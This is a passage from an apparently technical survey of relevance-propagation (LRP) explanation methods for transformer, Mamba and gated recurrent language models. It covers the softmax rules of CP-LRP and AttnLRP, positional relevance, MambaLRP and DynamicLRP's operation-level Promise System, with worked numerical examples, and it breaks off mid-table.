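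*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows that all these rules are equivalent to gradient times input with modified derivatives. The softmax rule uses the ordinary gradient, and halving the gradient at each product gives the half shares.

### A two-token example

Suppose token 2 attends to token 1 and to itself. Every query, key and value is a single number, so $d = 1$. The query of token 2 is 1, and the keys of tokens 1 and 2 are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0. The scores are therefore 1.10 and 0, and the softmax gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With values of 4 and −4, the contributions are 3 and −1, and the output is 2. Let the relevance of the output also be 2.

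CP-LRP holds 0.75 and 0.25 fixed, so the values receive 3 and −1.

AttnLRP splits each contribution equally between the value and its attention weight, so the values receive 1.5 and −0.5, and so do the weights. The relevance entering the softmax therefore totals 1. The score of token 1 receives $1.10 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 1) = 0.82$, and the score of token 2 receives 0 because that score is 0. AttnLRP then splits the 0.82 equally between the query and the key of token 1.

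| Recipient | Gradient times input | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Key of token 1 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query of token 2 | 1.65 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Total | 5.30 | 2 | 1.82 |

The excess of 3.30 in the first column is twice the covariance. In AttnLRP, the values receive half the output's relevance and the softmax passes on half the covariance, which is 0.82. AttnLRP would conserve relevance exactly only if the covariance equaled the output.

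Achtibat and colleagues say the bias absorbs part of the relevance, but the softmax can also create relevance. If the second value is −8 instead, the contributions are 3 and −2, and the output and its relevance are both 1. The softmax then receives a relevance of 0.5 and passes on 1.24.

### The dispute over the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues object that CP-LRP doesn't account for how attention weights are computed. In a question-answering model, a word such as "when" can direct a head toward a date without contributing any content to the head's output. CP-LRP gives the query no relevance in that head, even if it was decisive. It also can't identify important neurons inside the query and key projections, which a researcher may want to study.

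One reply is that CP-LRP is meant to answer a narrower question. *Playing the Network Backward*, which uses a similar rule, describes this as explaining the network conditional on its realised attention pattern. The word "when" can still receive relevance if its value contributes to the output in another head. But if it acts only through queries and keys, CP-LRP gives it no relevance, just as the LSTM rule gives none to an input that acts only through a gate.

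*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that AttnLRP's softmax rule does more harm than good. The benchmark is leave-one-out, which removes one token and measures the change in the output. The paper identifies two possible errors.

Equal attention scores produce equal attention weights by default, even without evidence from the input. You et al. say that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over inputs that had no effect. However, AttnLRP's formula doesn't do this when the scores are all zero. It multiplies by the score, so every score receives zero relevance and the bias absorbs the relevance instead.

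Their second objection is that a linear approximation is inaccurate when the scores are large but similar. For example, two scores of 5 give weights of 0.5 each. Lowering the second score to 0 raises the first weight to 0.993, but the linear approximation predicts 1.75, although no attention weight can exceed 1. The softmax rule relies on the same slopes, so its estimate of the effect of removing a token can be badly wrong.

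The opposite problem occurs when one attention weight is close to 1. The slopes of the softmax are then close to zero, so the scores, and therefore the query and key, receive almost no relevance even though attention is most concentrated. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that relevance still reaches the input through the values. It does, but the values receive only half of the head's relevance. The skip connection around the head loses none at this step, so the head counts for half as much relative to the skip connection as it does under CP-LRP.

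Earlier researchers tried two softmax rules that conserve relevance exactly. One passes relevance through unchanged, and the other spreads the bias equally over the inputs. In the two-token example, the first rule would give −0.5 to the second score, and the next step back would have to divide this by the score itself, which is 0. Achtibat and colleagues tested both rules on Llama 2 with a question about an Everest expedition. The relevance values reached about $10^{15}$ in size, compared with at most 4 under CP-LRP or AttnLRP. A bias that absorbs relevance is therefore a reasonable compromise for anyone who wants to propagate relevance through the softmax.

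The experiments don't settle whether relevance should be propagated through the softmax. You et al. found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out on BERT, particularly when they applied it in the middle and later layers. But they changed the softmax rule and the equal split together, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the softmax. They also show that the result of the equal split depends on how a product of several factors is grouped. They suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block at once, but have not tested this.

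Achtibat and colleagues report better faithfulness for AttnLRP than for CP-LRP, but about half of the gain on Llama 2 came from the feed-forward layers. The two methods differ little on standard vision transformers, where Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax if speed matters. Replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers made a much larger difference. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* reports that early implementations of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the feed-forward activations. Comparisons with those versions therefore also test the treatment of feed-forward activations.

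### Gates, experts and recent vision rules

The same choice arises outside attention. AttnLRP applies its equal split to the gated feed-forward layers of Llama 2. *RelP* (2025), which finds the internal components responsible for a model's behaviour, also uses an equal split to avoid doubling the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues extend CP-LRP to these layers by holding the gate constant and sending all the relevance through the other branch.

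Mixture-of-experts models replace a single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and use a small router to select a few of them for each token. The output is

$$y = \sum_i p_i \, \mathrm{FFN}_i(x), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_g x))$$

where TopK keeps the highest router scores. This has the same form as attention, with router weights instead of attention weights and expert outputs instead of values. AttnLRP gives half of each selected expert's contribution to the expert and half to its router weight, then applies the softmax rule to the router scores. Holding $p$ fixed would explain what the experts computed but not why the router chose them.

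When Mixtral 8x7b answered questions about a text, the most relevant token lay in the marked answer in 78% of cases without the router rule and 96% with it. This test favours maps that point to the answer, and Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also rely on other words. But since the experts' computation also depends on the token, the result suggests that ignoring the router loses useful information.

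Two vision methods from 2026 hold the attention weights fixed instead. *DAVE* (2026) treats a vision transformer as a linear transformation whose coefficients depend on the image. The gradient then has two parts, the coefficients and the way they vary with the image. *DAVE* discards the second part, which for a single attention head has the same effect as detaching $A$. Vision transformers also cut an image into square patches, and their attribution maps often show a grid. To suppress it, *DAVE* averages attributions over slightly transformed copies of the image and smooths the result.

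*Playing the Network Backward* also detaches the LayerNorm statistics and sends relevance only through the values. When it used the full gradient through the attention block instead, its score for locating the right object fell from 0.711 to 0.624. This is evidence against using the unmodified gradient, but it doesn't directly test AttnLRP, which halves the gradient at each product.

AttnLRP also remains in use. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses its transformer rules to score the tokens of models that process both text and images. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) use AttnLRP to infer which past variables influence later ones in a time series. They average the absolute values of the relevance scores over many samples, so the signed scores don't need to add up to the output.

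### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself has no information about token order, so transformers add positional encodings. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods did not account for these encodings.

The simplest positional encoding is a vector for each position, which the model adds to the token's embedding before the first layer. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 1.5, the corresponding entry of the position vector is 0.5, and their sum has relevance 2. The plain rule gives 1.5 to the token and 0.5 to the position. If the final map shows only the token's share, it omits the 0.5 assigned to the position.

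Bakish and colleagues prove that discarding the position vector's share of relevance violates conservation unless that share sums to zero (Lemma 3.1). In three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, the positional share was between 9% and 22% of all relevance. However, the lemma applies only to methods that report relevance for the embedding alone. Ali and colleagues measure relevance at the sum of the embedding and the position vector, so they lose none at this step.

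Other positional encodings act inside every attention layer. ALiBi adds a term to each attention score that depends on the distance between the two tokens, so part of the score's relevance belongs to position. Rotary encoding, which Llama uses, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Ordinary rules treat this rotation as a fixed linear layer. They conserve relevance but assign all of it to the content of the query and key.

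The method that Bakish and colleagues propose, positional-aware LRP (PA-LRP), gives every token an additional input for its position, with a separate one in each layer where position enters. These inputs collect relevance as follows:

- **Vectors added to the embeddings:** The position receives its share under the epsilon rule. Fixed sine and cosine encodings work the same way, since their values can be stored in a table.
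- **Rotary encoding:** The rotation matrix and the vector it rotates are two factors of a product. The matrix receives half the relevance of the rotated query and half that of the rotated key.
- **ALiBi:** The epsilon rule first separates the distance term from the rest of the score. It then divides the distance $i - j$ between the positions $i$ and $j$.

The last division can be unstable. For positions 100 and 99, the distance is 1, so the plain rule would assign 100 times the available relevance to one position and −99 times to the other. The experiments don't test this case because they use Llama and DeiT, which have rotary and learned positional encodings, respectively.

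PA-LRP uses AttnLRP for everything except position. At the end, it adds the positional relevance from all layers to the score of the token at that position, keeping only the positive entries. Entries of 3 and −1 therefore count as 3, and the final scores no longer add up to the model's output. Bakish and colleagues prove that their attention-level rules conserve relevance before this step (Lemma 3.2), but they assume that the underlying method already does. AttnLRP's softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance, as the two-token example showed.

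Positional relevance appears to contain useful information. In several tests on Llama models, it identified important tokens about as well as AttnLRP, without the relevance of the tokens' content.

In Lemma 3.3, Bakish and colleagues claim that ordinary rules are unfaithful when a task depends on position. Their proof uses a model with two tokens, ALiBi and no softmax, in which all the query, key and value weights are zero. The values consist only of a bias, and the output depends only on the tokens' positions. Ordinary rules assign zero to both tokens, which Bakish and colleagues count as a failure. But replacing either token would not change this model's output, so zero is the right score for the tokens' content. The missing relevance belongs to their positions, and a map that adds the relevance of content and position into one score per token can't show whether the word or its place in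 the sequence mattered.

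## Rules for selective state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no softmax over tokens and no query-key product, so the attention rules don't apply to them directly. But the difficulty is the same, because Mamba multiplies quantities that all depend on the input.

### The Mamba recurrence

A Mamba layer treats each feature of the sequence, or channel, separately. For a channel with inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$, it updates a hidden state $h_t$ and computes an output $y_t$ at every step, starting from $h_0 = 0$:

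$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$A_t$ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how much of the new input it adds, and $C_t$ how the state contributes to the output. Earlier state-space models used the same three parameters at every step, which made the layer linear. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) computed them from the current token instead and called such a layer selective.

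$B_t$ and $C_t$ are linear projections of the token. For $A_t$, the layer computes a positive step size $\Delta_t$ from the token and sets $A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned negative constant. The larger the step size, the more the current input replaces the old state, and when the step size is near zero the state barely changes. Gu and Dao tested selectivity on a task where the model must copy certain tokens and skip filler at random positions. In the Mamba architecture, switching from fixed to selective parameters raised accuracy from 56.4% to 99.8%.

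The recurrence sits inside a block with two branches. One branch consists of a linear layer, a short convolution, a SiLU activation and the recurrence. The other applies a linear layer and a SiLU to produce a gate. The block multiplies the results of the two branches and applies a final linear layer.

### Three leftover terms

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) found three places in this block where gradient times input fails to conserve relevance, and fixed each by detaching part of the computation from the gradient. Below, $f$ is the output being explained.

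The SiLU activation is $y = x\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. The product rule gives

$$x \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\big(\sigma(x) + x\sigma'(x)\big)x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,x^2\sigma'(x)$$

The first term on the right is the relevance of $y$. The second is a leftover that can be large enough to reverse the sign of the input's relevance. If $f = y$ and $x = -2$, the output is −0.24 and the leftover is 0.42, so the input receives 0.18. Detaching $\sigma(x)$ removes the leftover. LXT treats SiLU in transformers the same way.

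For the recurrence, the derivation compares two groups of quantities: $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ on the input side, and $h_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ on the output side. All the relevance of the first group comes from the second, so the totals should match. (To make the groups separate cleanly, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues rewrite the state so that it carries a copy of the current input, which doesn't change what the model computes.) Let $\theta_t$ stand for the parameters $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$. The chain rule gives

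$$x_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} + h_{t-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{t-1}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t}\big(A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t\big) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_{t-1}}\,C_{t-1}h_{t-1} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_t}\Big(\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t + \frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}h_{t-1}\Big)$$

The first two terms on the right are the relevances of $h_t$ and $y_{t-1}$. The third, the leftover, exists only because the parameters depend on the input. Detaching $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ at every step removes it. The relevance of $h_t$ then divides between $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ in proportion to $A_t h_{t-1}$ and $B_t x_t$, as under the plain rule. Detaching also takes the exponential and the rest of the step-size computation out of the backward pass, so none of those operations needs a rule.

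The gate multiplies the two branches, $y = z_A z_B$. After the first two repairs, each branch is linear in the block's input apart from biases, so the product has degree 2. Gradient times input therefore doubles the relevance, as it does at the products in attention. The repair detaches half of the output:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]_{\text{detached}}$$

Each branch then receives half the relevance, as under AttnLRP's equal split.

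Detaching only the gate $z_B$ would conserve relevance just as well, and would match the LSTM rule of Arras and colleagues, which gives all the relevance to the signal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues preferred the half split because it keeps the direction of the gradient and scored higher in their perturbation tests. They ruled out detaching $z_A$ because that branch is the block's only connection to earlier tokens. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) uses MambaLRP to compare an image model's attributions with human gaze, but describes MambaLRP's gate rule as sending all the relevance along the value path instead of half.

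Because Mamba computes the gate from the current token alone, the half split returns half of each block's relevance to the same position in the layer below, regardless of what the recurrence carried over from earlier tokens. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a Mamba model retrieve a passkey from a long text, the most relevant token was usually the one just before the generated token, and the evidence for the passkey usually came second. The half split may contribute to this, although language models also rely heavily on recent tokens.

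For the remaining layers, MambaLRP uses existing rules. It detaches the denominator of RMSNorm, as CP-LRP does for LayerNorm, and uses the plain rule in language models. In the convolutions of Vision Mamba, an image classifier, it uses a version of the gamma rule that also handles negative inputs. Detaching also saves time, as it does in CP-LRP. Without specialised GPU code, an explanation of Mamba-130M took 0.43 seconds with MambaLRP and 0.76 seconds with ordinary gradient times input.

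### A two-step example

Gu and Dao prove that the smallest selective recurrence, with a single number as its state, reduces to a gated average:

$$g_t = \sigma(w x_t + b), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

Here $1 - g_t$ plays the role of $A_t$ and $g_t$ that of $B_t$. Take $w = 0.275$, $b = 0$ and the inputs $x_1 = 4$ and $x_2 = -4$. The gates are about 0.75 and 0.25, so

$$h_1 = 0.75 \times 4 = 3, \qquad h_2 = 0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times (-4) = 1.25$$

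Suppose we want to explain the output $h_2$, whose relevance is 1.25. With the gates detached, LRP assigns 2.25 to the old state and −1 to $x_2$, then passes the 2.25 on to $x_1$.

If the gates are not detached, each input also affects the output through its gate. At both steps, the gate's derivative with respect to its input is $0.275 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.0515$. The derivative of $h_2$ with respect to $x_2$ is therefore $0.25 + 0.0515 \times (-4 - 3) = -0.11$, and multiplying it by $x_2 = -4$ gives 0.44. The same calculation for $x_1$ gives 2.87.

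| Input | Gradient times input | Gates detached |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 4$ | 2.87 | 2.25 |
| $x_2 = -4$ | 0.44 | −1 |
| Total | 3.31 | 1.25 |

The leftover from the gates is 2.06, more than the output itself, and it changes the sign of the second input's attribution.

The same contrast appears in full models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues plotted the output score against the summed relevance for Mamba-130M on film reviews and for Vim-S, a small Vision Mamba, on ImageNet photographs. Gradient times input severely violated conservation on both. With MambaLRP, the points moved close to the line where the two quantities are equal. The remaining gap comes from biases in the linear and convolution layers. The bias inside the step size does not contribute, because it lies in the detached part.

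### What constant selection parameters leave out

Conservation holds in the right-hand column of the table, but −1 is a questionable score for $x_2$. Setting $x_2$ to 0 would open its gate to 0.5 and raise the output from 1.25 to 1.5, so $x_2$ lowered the output by only 0.25 overall. Its content lowered the output by 1, but its effect on the gate raised it by 0.75, because the state kept three quarters of the stored 3 instead of half. Detaching the gate leaves out this second effect. Gradient times input includes it but overestimates it so much that $x_2$ appears to have raised the output.

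In Mamba, a token can contribute 0 to a channel and still determine whether that channel's state survives, because Mamba computes the step size from all of the token's channels. MambaLRP gives the token no relevance for this effect.

In one passkey example, the text contained the passkey 6300 and also the distracting sentence "Pass the key to room 6300." The model answered correctly, but MambaLRP traced part of the answer to the room number. This is useful because checking the answer alone would not have revealed it. The practical limit is that the attribution identifies which number the model drew on, but not which words caused the recurrence to retain that number.

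Detaching attention weights has the same kind of cost, and writing out the recurrence shows how close the two cases are:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} \big(C_t A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s\big)\, x_s$$

The expression in brackets acts as an attention weight from step $t$ to step $s$. Detaching it, or holding it fixed, is the counterpart of CP-LRP. In Mamba, the weight contains a factor $A_k$ for every token between $s$ and $t$, so detaching it withholds credit from the intervening tokens that preserved or erased the memory, as well as from the tokens at $s$ and $t$. *RUDDER* had already warned that giving an LSTM's gates no relevance may lead to inconsistencies.

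Under AttnLRP's equal split, half the relevance of each product $A_t h_{t-1}$ would go to $A_t$, so the relevance passed back along the state would halve at every step, leaving about 0.1% after ten steps. Attention avoids this decay because a layer reaches any earlier token through a single weighted sum. The case for detaching is therefore stronger in a recurrence than in attention, even though detaching also omits more there.

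### Mamba-2, hybrids and other gated models

As of late 2026, no published LRP rules appear to be designed for Mamba-2, for hybrids of recurrence and attention, or for newer gated recurrent models such as Gated DeltaNet. Pitorro and Treviso (2025) state in *LaTIM* that MambaLRP is defined only for the first version of Mamba. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say their rules also apply to other models with similar components, but ran their experiments on first-version Mamba models. Lee and Millan Arias report that their operation-level software covers nearly all of Mamba-130M's computation graph, but they report no faithfulness test on that model.

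Extending the rules to Mamba-2 looks straightforward in theory. Mamba-2 simplifies $A_t$ to one number multiplying the whole state and adds a normalisation layer after the gate. Detaching the selection parameters and the normalisation statistics would make both parts linear, so the conservation argument would still hold. Experiments are needed to test whether the resulting attributions would be any good.

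Hybrids of recurrent and attention layers are harder, and they matter more in practice. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison at eight billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers beat both pure designs. The obvious approach, combining MambaLRP with CP-LRP, would omit the recurrent layers' effect on attention queries. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in such models the recurrent layers carry the target of a search and build the representation from which a later attention layer forms its query, and CP-LRP gives queries no relevance. Using AttnLRP in the attention layers would restore the query's relevance, but MambaLRP would still treat the selection parameters in the recurrent layers as constants.

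LaTIM, a method outside LRP, splits each token's output vector into contributions from earlier tokens, for both versions of Mamba. It also treats the selection parameters and the gate as fixed, so it leaves out the same effects. The SiLU after the convolution prevents an exact split, and the approximation error nearly tripled from the first third of the layers to the last. In a copying task, LaTIM identified the copied tokens much better than MambaLRP. On word alignment in translation, MambaLRP did better than the LaTIM variant that combines all layers, and LaTIM did better only when Pitorro and Treviso chose its best single layer. They caution that hybrid models may need a different decomposition.

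*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns relevance-like scores to the gates that control what Gated DeltaNet's memory retains and writes. The method runs the model twice, once on the original text and once with the tokens to be explained replaced by an end-of-sequence marker, and divides up the difference in the log-probability of a fixed response. For a product, each factor's change is weighted by the average of the other factor over the two runs, so the gates receive scores and the totals still match the measured difference. The paper applies the method to Qwen3.5-9B, which combines Gated DeltaNet with attention.

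Applying the product rule at each step of the two-step example, with both inputs set to 0 in the second run, gives 1.875 to $x_1$ and −0.625 to $x_2$. The scores add up to 1.25, and the second includes 0.375 for preserving the earlier memory. Both equal the Shapley values for this example. So conservation doesn't require ignoring selection. The method does require a second run of the model on a reference input that the user has to choose, and a different reference would change the scores.

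## Propagating relevance through single tensor operations

The methods described so far mostly edit a model's code, or attach rules to its modules, so that the backward pass gives the desired result. DynamicLRP, which Lee and Millan Arias published in December 2025 and revised in February 2026, does not change the model. It has one propagation rule for each of 47 tensor operations and applies these rules to the record of operations that deep learning software already keeps.

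### The computation graph

DynamicLRP is written for the PyTorch library, which records the operations on tensors in a computation graph as a model runs. Each node represents one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and has edges to the operations that produced its inputs. The edges lead from the model's output back to its inputs and parameters, where the graph ends. The graph has no loops, because no operation depends on its own output.

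Each node also has a function for backpropagation. It takes the derivative of the explained output with respect to the operation's result and returns the derivatives with respect to the operation's inputs. For a product $ab$, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$ and vice versa, so the node must store both numbers during the forward pass. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, a power stores its input, while an exponential stores its result, which is also its derivative. PyTorch generally stores only what it needs to compute derivatives.

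PyTorch builds a new graph on every run, so if the model's code contains a condition or a loop, the graph contains only the operations that ran. This suits LRP, which also explains one run at a time. But PyTorch builds the graph only while recording is on. Programs that only need predictions often switch recording off to save time and memory, which leaves LRP without a graph to work through.

Operation-level LRP replaces the derivative function at each node with a propagation rule, so conservation becomes a condition on single operations. Most of DynamicLRP's rules are familiar:

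- Matrix multiplications and convolutions use the epsilon or gamma rule.
- Activation functions pass relevance through unchanged.
- The softmax and the products inside attention can use AttnLRP's rules, which the user can switch on or off.
- Operations that only rearrange numbers, such as reshaping and transposing, return each number's relevance to the place the number came from. PyTorch's gradient functions already do this with derivatives, so DynamicLRP reuses them.

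Some of the 47 operations are composite, including the softmax, layer normalisation, batch normalisation and a fused form of attention. They are on the list because PyTorch can record each of them as a single node. DynamicLRP can also break a fused operation into parts that it has rules for.

If several later operations used the same tensor, each sends relevance back to it, and DynamicLRP must add up these contributions before it applies the rule for the node that produced the tensor. It therefore counts how many operations used each node's result, lowers the count by one whenever one of them sends relevance back, and processes the node when the count reaches zero. This order, called a topological order, ensures that each node's rule runs only once.

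### The missing operands of an addition

For an addition $c = a + b$, DynamicLRP divides relevance by absolute value:

$$R_a = \frac{|a|}{|a| + |b|} R_c, \qquad R_b = \frac{|b|}{|a| + |b|} R_c$$

This is the rule that Otsuki and colleagues used for the residual connections in ResNet.

The rule needs the values of $a$ and $b$, but PyTorch stores neither because the derivative of $a + b$ with respect to either operand is always 1. Sums and means over a tensor have the same problem. Since every transformer block contains residual additions, a simple operation-level program would fail almost immediately.

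The problem comes from this particular rule and isn't inherent in addition. Under the plain rule, the backward pass can carry a coefficient $k$, as in the earlier comparison with the gradient, and multiply by the actual numbers only at the model's input. If $R_c = kc$, then $R_a = ka$ and $R_b = kb$, so the program can copy $k$ to both branches without knowing either value. This is why LXT's gradient form needs no special rule for additions. With absolute values, the coefficient for $a$ becomes

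$$k \, \mathrm{sign}(a) \, \frac{a + b}{|a| + |b|}$$

which depends on both operands.

The gradient form also lets LRP use the library's fast code. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses LRP to build graphs of how relevance moves between the tokens' hidden states in two layers of a language model. With $n$ tokens, this would normally take $n$ backward passes, one for each target. Because the method is a modified gradient, PyTorch can process $B$ targets together, which reduces the number of passes to $n/B$, rounded up. DynamicLRP lacks this convenience but allows any rule to be chosen for each operation.

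### How a promise finds a missing value

When PyTorch has not stored the operands of an addition, they can be recomputed from other values it has stored. Every path through the graph ends at a parameter or a model input, and these values are available as long as gradient tracking is on for the input. Usually an operation much closer to the addition has stored values that can be used instead. Lee and Millan Arias call their method for retrieving the operands the Promise System.

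A promise is a record attached to the node that lacks its operands, the origin node. It holds the relevance that has arrived there, with empty slots for the missing operands and for the relevance each of them will receive. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It starts one branch of the search for each missing operand and follows the graph toward the model's input.
2. At a node that has not stored the necessary values, it adds two functions to the branch. One repeats the node's forward operation, and the other applies its relevance rule.
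3. It stops at the first node whose output it can read or recompute from stored tensors. This is the argument node.
4. It runs the recorded forward operations on that output, working back up to the origin node. This forward chain reproduces the missing operand.
5. Once every slot for an operand is full, it applies the origin node's rule to divide the relevance.
6. It sends each share down its branch through the recorded relevance rules. At the end of this backward chain, the normal traversal resumes from the argument node.

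If nodes $B$, $C$ and $D$ lie between the origin node $A$ and the argument node $E$, and $y_E$ is the output of $E$, the missing operand is

$$x_A = \mathrm{fwd}_B(\mathrm{fwd}_C(\mathrm{fwd}_D(y_E)))$$

The relevance then passes through the rules of $B$, $C$ and $D$ in the opposite order. The program visits each of these nodes once during the search and doesn't have to traverse the graph again to deliver the relevance.

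### A residual addition with numbers

One example is a small residual block with five operations. The matrix multiplication on the main branch keeps the first entry of its input and reverses the sign of the second. The skip branch swaps the two entries, to represent the reshaping and transposing that often occur in real code.

| Node | Operation | Output | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Matrix multiplication before the block | (3, 1) | Both factors |
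| C | ReLU on the main branch | (3, 1) | Its result |
| B | Matrix multiplication on the main branch | (3, −1) | Both factors |
| D | Swap on the skip branch | (1, 3) | None |
| A | Addition of the two branches | (4, 2) | None |

Suppose the quantity to explain is the sum of the two final entries, which is 6. The relevance at A is then (4, 2).

A has no operands, so DynamicLRP creates a promise there. One branch reaches B, where the program recomputes (3, −1) from the stored factors and fills the first slot. The program can't continue past B yet, because B's relevance depends on the other operand. The second branch passes through D, where the program records the swap, and reaches E.

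At this point the normal processing order causes a deadlock. E must receive relevance from both C and D before it can be processed, because both used its output. But C depends on B, B depends on the promise, and the promise depends on the value stored at E. Residual connections create this pattern because the skip branch and the main branch start from the same tensor.

A pre-promise solves this by letting the program read a node's value before the node passes on relevance. It has a link for sending values up to the original promise, but at first none for sending relevance down. In the example, the program recomputes (3, 1) at E, and the forward chain swaps the entries to give (1, 3), which fills the second slot.

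The promise can now divide the relevance. In the first entry, the main branch contributed 3 and the skip branch 1, so they receive relevance of 3 and 1. In the second entry, the contributions were −1 and 3, so the relevance of 2 splits into 0.5 and 1.5. The skip branch therefore receives (1, 1.5), which the backward chain swaps to (1.5, 1) before passing it to E. The main branch receives (3, 0.5), which passes through B and C unchanged because each entry of B's output depends on only one entry of its input.

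When this relevance arrives, E has received all of its relevance. The program adds the missing link, turning the pre-promise into an ordinary branch, and E continues with a total of (4.5, 1.5). These sum to 6, so the block conserves relevance.

The example also shows a drawback of using absolute values. The second entry of E raised the final total by 1 through the skip branch and lowered it by 1 through the main branch, so it had no net effect. The plain rule reflects this by assigning (6, 0), but DynamicLRP's addition rule gives the second entry a quarter of all the relevance.

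### Promises inside promises

A search can also reach another addition. Suppose a model computes $(p + q) + r$ with $p = 2$, $q = 1$ and $r = -1$, and the result, 2, has relevance 2. The outer addition needs the value of $p + q$, but the inner addition has not stored its operands either. DynamicLRP creates a second promise at the inner addition and links it to the branch that arrived there, and these linked promises form a promise tree.

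The program fills the tree from the bottom. It finds 2 and 1 for the inner promise, adds them, and passes 3 up to the outer promise. The outer addition then assigns a relevance of 1.5 to $p + q$ and 0.5 to $r$. The inner addition splits the 1.5 into 1 for $p$ and 0.5 for $q$.

Six types of operation can create promises: additions, sums, means, concatenation, stacking, and unbinding, which separates a tensor into slices. Some create a promise every time, and others only when an unfinished promise reaches them. Concatenation belongs to the second group because dividing relevance among the joined pieces requires only their sizes, but completing a promise that depends on the joined tensor requires searching for the values of each piece.

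When several promises reach the same node, DynamicLRP merges them into one branch. This branch continues the search, supplies the recovered value to all of them and later adds up their relevance. Merging prevents the program from repeating the same search, and the argument about running time depends on it.

### Running time, memory and caching

Let the graph have $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, and let $C_{\mathrm{fwd}}$ and $C_{\mathrm{bwd}}$ be the costs of the most expensive single forward and backward steps. Lee and Millan Arias prove that the whole procedure, including the model's forward pass, takes time

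$$O\big((C_{\mathrm{fwd}} + C_{\mathrm{bwd}})(n + m)\big)$$

The forward pass, the preparation of the graph and the backward traversal all fit within this bound. The forward chains add at most $\delta$ forward steps, where $\delta$ is the total length of all the searches. Because the program merges promises that meet, no two branches contain the same intermediate node, so $\delta$ can't exceed $n$. The running time therefore grows with the size of the graph at the same rate as in ordinary backpropagation.

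The theorem gives a memory overhead of $O(|V_P| \cdot S)$, where $|V_P|$ is the number of nodes that can create promises and $S$ is the size of the largest stored activation. The reasoning is that each promise holds a limited number of tensors, none larger than $S$. The proof ends with a different bound, $O(\delta \cdot S)$, which is the same or looser for every model measured.

The searches are usually short. The table counts the promises in four models and the intermediate nodes that their branches passed through.

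| Model | Nodes in graph | Promises | Intermediate nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90 | 32 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 779 | 224 | 27 |
| RoBERTa-large, a language model | 1,465 | 243 | 48 |
| Flan-T5-large, a language model | 5,713 | 798 | 348 |

A version of Flan-T5-large with LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices added beside the original weights) had nearly twice as many nodes but only 847 promises. Its searches were longer, though, and passed through 1,524 intermediate nodes.

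DynamicLRP can also save the path of each promise and treat it as a single node the next time it explains the same model. The saved paths give the location of every missing value in advance, so DynamicLRP can set an order of computation that avoids deadlocks. This reduces the overhead of traversing the graph from $O(n + m)$ to $O(n)$.

Caching relies on the model producing the same graph each time. The usual classifiers and transformers do this, but PyTorch allows the graph to change between inputs. For example, a mixture-of-experts model that runs only the selected experts could need different paths for different inputs.

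### Coverage and cost

To test how general the rules are, Lee and Millan Arias examined the computation graphs of 15 models that process images, text, audio or charts. In the December 2025 version, DynamicLRP had a rule for 31,440 of 31,465 nodes. Of the 25 nodes without one, 24 were a variant of the split operation in Mamba-130M and one was a weight normalisation in Wav2Vec2, a speech model. The revised version covers 31,464 nodes, including all 3,421 in Mamba-130M. The counts for the individual models add up to 30,865, not 31,465, but with only one node missing, coverage is above 99.99% with either total.

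VGG16 uses 9 types of operation, Llama 3.2 1B uses 24, and Mamba-130M uses 26, the most of any model in the test. A new architecture is therefore likely to consist largely of operations that already have rules, which supports the argument for working with operations. By contrast, Zennit's *Getting started* warns that Zennit works only on models built strictly from PyTorch modules, including their activation functions.

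But coverage only counts the nodes that have some rule, not whether the rule is suitable or the resulting attributions are faithful. The test included no mixture-of-experts models or hybrids of attention and recurrence, and its largest models have only about a billion parameters. The set of possible nodes also isn't strictly limited, because PyTorch lets developers define custom operations with their own backward functions. Such an operation can compute an entire layer and still appear as one node.

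Computing requirements vary by tool. The measurements below are for explaining images, and the memory figures are for peak GPU memory use.

| Model | Method | Images per second | Memory |
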